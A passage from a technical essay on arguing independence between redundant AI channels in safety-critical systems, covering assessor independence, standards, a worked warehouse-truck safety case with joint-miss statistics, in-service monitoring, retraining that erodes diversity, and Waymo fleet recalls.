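A conventional checker avoids some of these problems. In *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, Wei and Zhu (2026) have a language model draft code and use established formal-verification tools to check mathematically whether the code has a stated property. The tools share no training data with the model. However, someone has to state the right property. If a model translates "stop for people" into a property that covers only standing people, the tools can correctly prove that a dangerous routine meets it. Wei and Zhu's method does not require the developer to read the formal models, so a safety-critical project would need someone else to compare them with the original requirement.

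### When two organisations use the same model

IEC 61508-1, the part of the general standard that covers management and assessment, requires safety assessors to be more independent when the possible consequences of a failure are more serious. An independent person may be enough if a failure could cause only minor injury, while more serious consequences call for an independent department and then an independent organisation. The requirement protects against assessors who are reluctant to criticise their own work or their employer's product.

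Sion and April explain that IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying systems and software, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. In their adaptation for AI checkers, the checker should not see the builder's conversation or reasoning, the builder should not be able to start, configure or stop the checker, and the checker should gain nothing from approving the product. They treat using a different model for the checker than for the builder as optional.

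Suppose the truck's maker asks a language model to list the hazards of its braking system, and the list omits a person lying on the floor. An assessor from another company asks the same model whether anything is missing, and its answer also omits this hazard. The assessor has a separate employer, manager and budget, so the organisational requirement is met, but the maker and the assessor have effectively consulted one source on this hazard.

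*The Competence Shadow* (2026) points out that two tables of possible failures can look identical even if engineers thought through one and merely accepted a model's suggestions in the other. It recommends that assessors ask how each part of the analysis was produced. They should also ask which model and version the maker used, and write their own list of hazards before consulting any model. An assessment company could also test its model by deleting known hazards from old analyses and recording which ones the model identifies as missing.

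Human experts are not fully independent either, since they share textbooks, training and habits. Spiro cites error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. At those values, ten people would count as roughly three to five independent forecasters. An independent organisation is still valuable, but it loses part of the benefit the standard intends if it relies on the maker's model.

### AI tools whose outputs someone verifies

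In a 2026 conference paper, EASA suggested that an AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If a safety-related activity relies on an output without such verification, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. The paper is not binding on applicants.

The rule is sensible for a tool whose output a reviewer can check completely, such as a calculation. It works less well for a tool that produces a list. If a model suggests 40 hazards and an engineer confirms all 40, that check won't reveal a forty-first hazard that the model missed. The reviewer would have to search for hazards separately, which would use up much of the time the tool saved.

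Since EASA does not define "independently", an applicant might propose a second language model as the verifier. The experiments above are a strong reason not to accept this without testing the two models together. An applicant who wants to avoid qualification has a better case with a conventional tool or a person who works from the original requirements.

### General AI frameworks and concentration rules

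Documents on AI in general cover suppliers and management more than shared errors. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for model providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its documentation form includes an entry for any earlier models the provider used to develop the new one. This is the most useful disclosure for a developer checking whether two products have the same base model, but it would not reveal that two separately trained models learned from similar data.

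Under the code, providers of the most capable models should also make their safeguards robust against attacks. A provider could test each safeguard separately and still not know whether one attack defeats them all. If a plant relies on one model to refuse approval for dangerous restarts and on a second to filter the first model's answers, its operators need to test both with the same reports.

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework recommends assessment by independent assessors or by internal experts who did not develop the system. It also recommends plans for failures of high-risk third-party systems. It calls for diversity among the people who manage AI risks, but not among the models. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI lists "algorithmic monocultures", the repeated use of the same model, as a risk, but sets no limit or test for it. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management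 systems, includes controls on suppliers, data and tools. A certificate can show that a company manages these systematically, but it is not evidence that two models the company uses make different mistakes.

Financial regulation comes closer to addressing dependence on a single source. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a bank that plans to buy an important digital service must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the bank already depends on the same or closely connected suppliers. It must also weigh alternatives, such as using several suppliers. These rules mainly address the risk that a supplier will fail or stop its service, so using two unconnected suppliers counts as diversification even if their models give the same wrong answers.

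A safety case could record the supplier, version and base model of each language model used in the plant or by engineers and assessors during development. For each base model, a safety engineer could then ask which decisions would be wrong if it had a blind spot. If those include both the decision to restart a pump and the check on that decision, a contract with a second supplier is not enough, and the plant needs a pressure limit or interlock that works without either model.

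## Writing, judging and maintaining the independence argument

In an assurance case, the developer explains how test results, design records and an inventory of shared causes of failure support a stated claim, because this evidence does not show by itself that a system is safe. An assessor looks for weak steps in the argument. For two AI channels, the developer has to explain why both will rarely fail on the same demand. The explanation also has to stay true after release, when new data, suppliers and customers can undermine it.

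### What existing methods contribute

UL 4600, the US standard for autonomous products, requires the developer to write a safety case and have an independent assessor examine it. The case must cover redundancy and common cause failure, among other topics. The standard does not prescribe an architecture or a pass mark, so the developer chooses what evidence to give that a single cause will not disable both channels, and the assessor judges whether that evidence is convincing.

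AMLAS, a method from the University of York, gives more detailed guidance for a single network. It divides the work into six stages (scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment) and provides a template argument for each. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies similar steps to a camera network that recognises stop signs.

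The argument starts with a safety analysis of the whole vehicle, which sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Hawkins uses this limit to derive the requirement that the network detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. The network must also score at least 0.90 on a measure that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. Other parts of the argument cover the data, the choice of model and the verification.

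A claim about joint failures would belong in the argument for the whole vehicle, which has several parallel channels. ISO/PAS 8800 helps support that claim by requiring developers to report an AI system's known weaknesses to the team responsible for the vehicle. If the reported weaknesses of both the camera and the lidar include heavy rain, that team knows to look for joint misses in heavy rain.

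Hawkins has people outside the development team create the verification data. This makes the testers independent of the developers but doesn't show that the channels are independent of each other. The development log is more useful for checking that, because it records the reason for each design decision, including the decision to start training from a network built for an autonomous truck. If a second channel's log listed the same truck network, an assessor would quickly find the common cause.

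### Architectural evidence in aviation research

In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, NASA researchers Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) define evidence as a record from development together with a statement of fact that someone can verify. By this definition, a list of training images becomes evidence of diversity only when the developer adds a checkable statement, for example that no image appears in both channels' training sets.

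Their section on architecture covers monitors, filters that keep unsuitable inputs away from a model, and runtime assurance, but not redundant models. They also leave open how much evidence is enough for a given level of risk. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, an FAA report from June 2026, also assesses runtime assurance, along with contingency management, and recommends new standards specific to AI.

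In a July 2026 research report for the FAA, which does not represent agency policy, GE researchers describe a hypothetical DAL A system with redundant networks. The system steers an aircraft along the runway centreline after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings feed three networks, each of which estimates the aircraft's position and heading.

They argue for safety by showing that the software has three properties:

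- Intent means that the requirements correctly describe what users need.
- Correctness means that the software meets those requirements under foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity means that nothing else in the software has an unacceptable effect.

Innocuity is the hardest to show, because a network can give a wrong answer to a valid input it has never seen. Requirements on the network cannot rule this out. The researchers therefore require the flight management system, which receives the three answers, to announce a failure if all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

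The system gives no warning if all three networks make the same error. The study gives reason for concern because it selects a single model, trained on simulated images from a camera on the right wing at one airport. At night, the model's squared error is four to six times as large as in other conditions. If all three subsystems ran this model, darkness would degrade all three at once. The argument for Innocuity would then need evidence about joint errors at night, or a position source that does not depend on images.

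### Ladkin's objection to the ISO/IEC description of AI

An argument about redundancy must also identify which parts of a system have learned their behaviour. Ladkin criticises ISO/IEC's 2024 report on AI and functional safety on this point. The report describes an AI system as a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that uses the model to produce outputs such as predictions. It compares the algorithm to an ordinary software library, which engineers can often assure by existing methods.

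Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive flight control. NASA flew a modified F-15 in which a neural network helped the pilot keep control even when some control surfaces no longer worked. In such a system, the network is part of the controller and produces commands instead of predictions, so a wrong command can cause harm directly. Ladkin also objects that the ISO/IEC report never defines "model" or "algorithm". These flaws matter in practice because, as Ladkin points out, courts may treat even a purely informative report as a guide to good practice.

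The objection is convincing for adaptive controllers but matters less for an obstacle detector, whose network produces something like a prediction for ordinary software to use. Ladkin does not discuss correlated errors, but they could arise in the flight example because the network and the conventional controller receive the same sensor inputs, so one faulty sensor can cause errors in both. Some adaptive networks also continue to learn in flight, so an independence argument that was sound at take-off may no longer hold at landing. The draft TS 22440 series could offer a description that fits such systems.

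### An example case for two AI channels

Suppose a driverless warehouse truck stops if either a camera network or a lidar network detects a person in its path. Because the truck is slow and has a contact bumper, let us say, the hazard analysis tolerates one joint miss in 10,000 encounters. The maker makes this claim:

*In the conditions that version 3 of the operational design domain describes, camera model 2.1 and lidar model 1.4 both fail to detect a person in time in at most 1 of 10,000 encounters, with 95% confidence.*

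The argument rests mainly on a joint test of 50,000 encounters, in which both networks missed the same person once. The upper bound on the joint failure probability is

upper bound = u / N

where N is the number of encounters and u depends on the number of joint misses. At 95% confidence, u is 3.00 for no joint misses, 4.74 for one and 6.30 for two. The bound is therefore 4.74 / 50,000, or 0.95 in 10,000, just within the claim.

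| Step in the argument | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The networks rarely miss the same person | One joint miss in 50,000 encounters | Each encounter is a separate event | A second joint miss, which raises the bound to 1.26 in 10,000 |
| The tests resemble service | Survey of lighting, clothing and posture in customers' warehouses | Customers use the truck only in the surveyed conditions | A customer with a cold store, if no test includes cold-store clothing |
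| Neither network trained on the test encounters | Recording sites and dates, comparison of image fingerprints | The suppliers' records are complete | Training images from a test site |
| The maker has dealt with known shared causes | Inventory of shared causes, with a remedy or justification for each | The suppliers disclosed their base models and label sources | One labelling model that supplied labels for both networks |
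| Faults elsewhere do not disable both channels | Tests of the complete truck with dirty lenses, delayed data and power loss | Technicians calibrate each sensor separately | One calibration error that affects both sensors |
| The result applies to the truck on sale | Version numbers and checksums | Nobody changes a model without a new analysis | Retraining of either network |

The case relies directly on the number of people both networks missed in the test, so it neither claims nor assumes that the networks fail independently. The camera network missed 60 people and the lidar network missed 90, so independence would predict about 0.1 joint misses. There was one joint miss, which is too few to show whether the failures are correlated.

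The maker can add a supporting claim about how much the second channel helps. The lidar network detected 59 of the 60 people that the camera network missed. With 95% confidence, the lidar network misses at most about 8% of the people the camera network misses, so adding it reduces the camera network's misses at least twelvefold. If the maker had multiplied the two networks' miss rates instead, it would have estimated a reduction of more than 500-fold.

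### How an assessor tests the case

An assessor who looks only for missing documents may approve a well-organised case for an unsafe truck. It is more productive to look for facts that would make the claim false. The assessor could ask:

1. Which versions of the two models does each piece of evidence cover?
2. How many joint misses occurred, and in how many separate encounters?
3. Who chose the test encounters, and had either development team seen them?
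4. Which people does each network miss, and where do the two lists overlap?
5. What do the channels still share, and who checked the suppliers' answers?
6. What result would have made the maker withdraw the claim?
7. If both networks miss a person in service, how will anyone find out?

A common mistake is to infer that networks are independent because separate teams developed them, when the teams may have used the same images or labelling rules. The fourth question tests for this. If both teams' networks miss crouching workers, separating the teams did not prevent a shared weakness.

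Another defect is overlap between training and test data. Suppose the assessor discovers that 10,000 of the 50,000 test encounters come from a site that also supplied training images. If those encounters are excluded and the joint miss is among the remaining 40,000, the bound rises to 4.74 / 40,000, or 1.19 in 10,000, and the claim fails. The maker could restore the claim by testing about 7,400 new encounters, provided none produces another joint miss.

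Agogino and colleagues warn that testing can give biased results if it is not independent of development. They describe adaptive stress testing, in which a learning program changes the simulated environment to provoke failures. The truck's maker could use such a program to search for encounters that both networks miss. The results would reveal weaknesses but could not give a failure rate in service, because the program deliberately searches for failures.

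Average accuracy is a third poor substitute for evidence of joint performance. In the stop-sign example, a network meets the 95% requirement whether it misses 5% of the frames of every sign or all the frames of 50 signs in 1,000. If a backup network has the same average, the two averages don't show whether it misses the same 50 signs or 50 others.

These defects do not prove that the truck is dangerous. The maker may be able to fix them by collecting more evidence, lowering the speed or making a weaker claim that still satisfies the hazard analysis.

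### Recording data that could disprove the claim

EASA's 2024 concept paper extends the safety assessment into service with two objectives. Under SA-02, the applicant identifies which data to record to detect events and trends that could erode the safety margin, and to check that design assumptions still hold. Under SA-03, the applicant defines metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance. The data should cover accidents and near misses, and be detailed enough for analysts to find root causes and trigger corrective action.

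For aircraft, EASA suggests meeting SA-03 through candidate certification maintenance requirements, which are periodic checks proposed as mandatory in the safety analysis. EASA's typical example of a design assumption is the range of operating conditions, and neither objective mentions independence between channels. But if the safety assessment relies on errors being uncorrelated, that is also a design assumption, and the applicant should monitor it.

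Joint misses are hard to record because the two networks agree when both miss a person, so a recorder that saves data only when the channels disagree will save nothing. To find these misses, the truck's maker needs a source of information outside both channels, such as the bumper switch, emergency stops by staff or a random sample of recordings that people review.

EASA anticipates that applicants will update their initial analysis with service data. The maker can use this calculation to choose a threshold. Suppose 40 trucks each encounter ten people a day, 250 days a year. They have 50,000 encounters in six months, which the maker adds to the 50,000 encounters and one joint miss from the test.

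| Joint misses in six months of service | Upper bound for test and service combined | Claim of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 in 10,000 | Holds |
| 3 | 0.92 in 10,000 | Holds |
| 4 | 1.05 in 10,000 | Fails |

The maker can therefore decide before the first delivery to suspend the claim if a fourth joint miss occurs within six months. It should still investigate the first three, since any of them could reveal a gap that affects every truck.

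The combined figure reacts slowly because good test results can hide a recent deterioration. Joint near-misses are more frequent, so they give an earlier warning. The maker could count one whenever the first network to detect a person does so with less than half a second to spare. If the test produced 100 of these, the fleet should have about 17 a month. Chance alone would produce 28 or more in less than 1% of months, so 28 is a reasonable trigger for a new analysis.

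Other indicators can show why the risk is changing:

| Indicator | Trigger for a new analysis |
|---|---|
| Share of the camera network's misses that the lidar network also misses | More than 8% |
| Rate of disagreement between the networks | A clear rise, or a clear fall after an update |
| Share of encounters in each type of condition | More darkness, glare or unusual clothing than in the tests |
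| Data, labels, base models and tools that both networks use | Any new shared item |

A fall in disagreement needs checking because it can mean either fewer mistakes or more shared ones.

### How updates make channels more alike

Two networks can lose their diversity when their maker retrains them on pooled fleet data. Suppose the truck's camera and lidar networks originally learned from recordings of different warehouses. After release, the trucks record data from both sensors, and the maker retrains both networks on the combined data. To save money, the maker uses the lidar network's detections to label the camera images. When the lidar network misses a worker lying on the floor, the matching camera image gets the label "clear floor", and the camera network learns the same mistake.

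Ordinary release tests can make such an update look successful. The following figures are for an imagined repeat of the joint test.

| Misses in 50,000 encounters | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Camera network | 60 | 40 |
| Lidar network | 90 | 60 |
| Both networks | 1 | 10 |
| Only one network | 148 | 80 |

Each network misses a third fewer people, so a team that tests them separately would approve the release. But joint misses have increased tenfold, and the upper bound has risen to about 3.4 in 10,000. The drop in disagreements from 148 to 80 is a sign of the problem.

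The maker's choice of new training data can make this worse. If the trucks save only encounters in which the networks disagree, retraining corrects mistakes that one network already catches, and the new data never includes the people whom both networks miss.

A supplier's update can reduce diversity without either development team noticing. The supplier of the lidar network might replace its labelling model with a newer one that the camera team already uses. Both suppliers might also adopt the same new version of a training library, and so introduce the same bug.

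The maker might also replace both networks with smaller ones distilled from a single large model, perhaps to fit them onto cheaper chips. The new networks would still have separate sensors but could share the large model's mistakes.

The maker should therefore repeat the joint test after retraining either network, changing a label source or base model, or moving a sensor. A new type of site also calls for a new test if the earlier test did not cover its conditions. If some trucks receive the new camera model first and others receive the new lidar model first, the fleet may contain four combinations of old and new versions. Each combination needs its own joint test unless the maker prevents mixed versions.

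Each repeat of a test needs new encounters, because a team that adds every missed encounter to the training data will probably see fewer misses the next time it runs the same test, even if the networks have not improved elsewhere. In their runway report for the FAA, GE researchers keep development and qualification data separate to avoid this kind of influence.

### One model in every vehicle

Vehicles in a fleet that all run the same model share the same learned errors. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 4,488 vehicles in November 2026. If each met a particular confusing road layout once in ten years, the fleet would meet it about 449 times a year, more than once a day. The risk per vehicle would be no higher than in a smaller fleet, but the company would have little time between the first failure and the next.

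Recall documents reflect this. The US road safety regulator's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (NHTSA, 2024) covers 444 Waymo driving systems and estimates that 100% of them had the defect. If the defect were a worn mechanical part, the share would often be much smaller.

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 systems because their software could let a vehicle enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving, according to NHTSA (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the regulator attributed the problem to the system failing to detect closure signs in some situations and giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards in others.

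*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight similar incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. The new recall covered all 4,488 vehicles, across both the fifth and sixth generations of the driving system. Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

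The autumn incidents may not have had the same causes as the June incidents. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo described only unusual circumstances in which a vehicle may enter a closed lane and continue, and that it was still working on a remedy. None of these accounts attributes the incidents to redundant AI channels failing together, so the incidents are not evidence of how strongly such channels' errors correlate.

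The two causes from June would also need different remedies. If a car fails to detect a closure sign, a second channel that looks for cones or checks a list of road closures might help. If the car detects the sign but gives more weight to another hazard, adding a perception channel will not help, because the error comes after perception. An investigator has to know which happened before recommending more redundancy.

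The incidents illustrate how a problem can recur across a fleet. Rivers describes three taxis that drove into an active construction zone, apparently on 9 November. An analyst should record this as one situation that three vehicles handled wrongly, because counting three unrelated failures would hide what the vehicles had in common.

A remedy also needs its own evidence. The October incidents began less than four months after the June recall. In a separate case, NHTSA is investigating whether a late 2025 software update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update. A maker should treat "the update fixes the problem" as a new safety claim, with its own tests and a threshold for withdrawing it.

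Shared software can also improve safety, because one good correction can reach every vehicle and the company can restrict the whole fleet just as quickly. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car encountered an impassable flooded road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists operational changes made to the driving system that same day. The interim measure for the closed freeway lanes was also to keep the cars away from the hazard.

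Releasing an update to a few vehicles first helps less with rare situations. If 45 of the 4,488 vehicles tried a new model for a month, there would be only about a 31% chance that any of them would meet the once-in-ten-years layout. The company therefore also needs a plan to restrict where the whole fleet drives as soon as one vehicle reveals a dangerous error.
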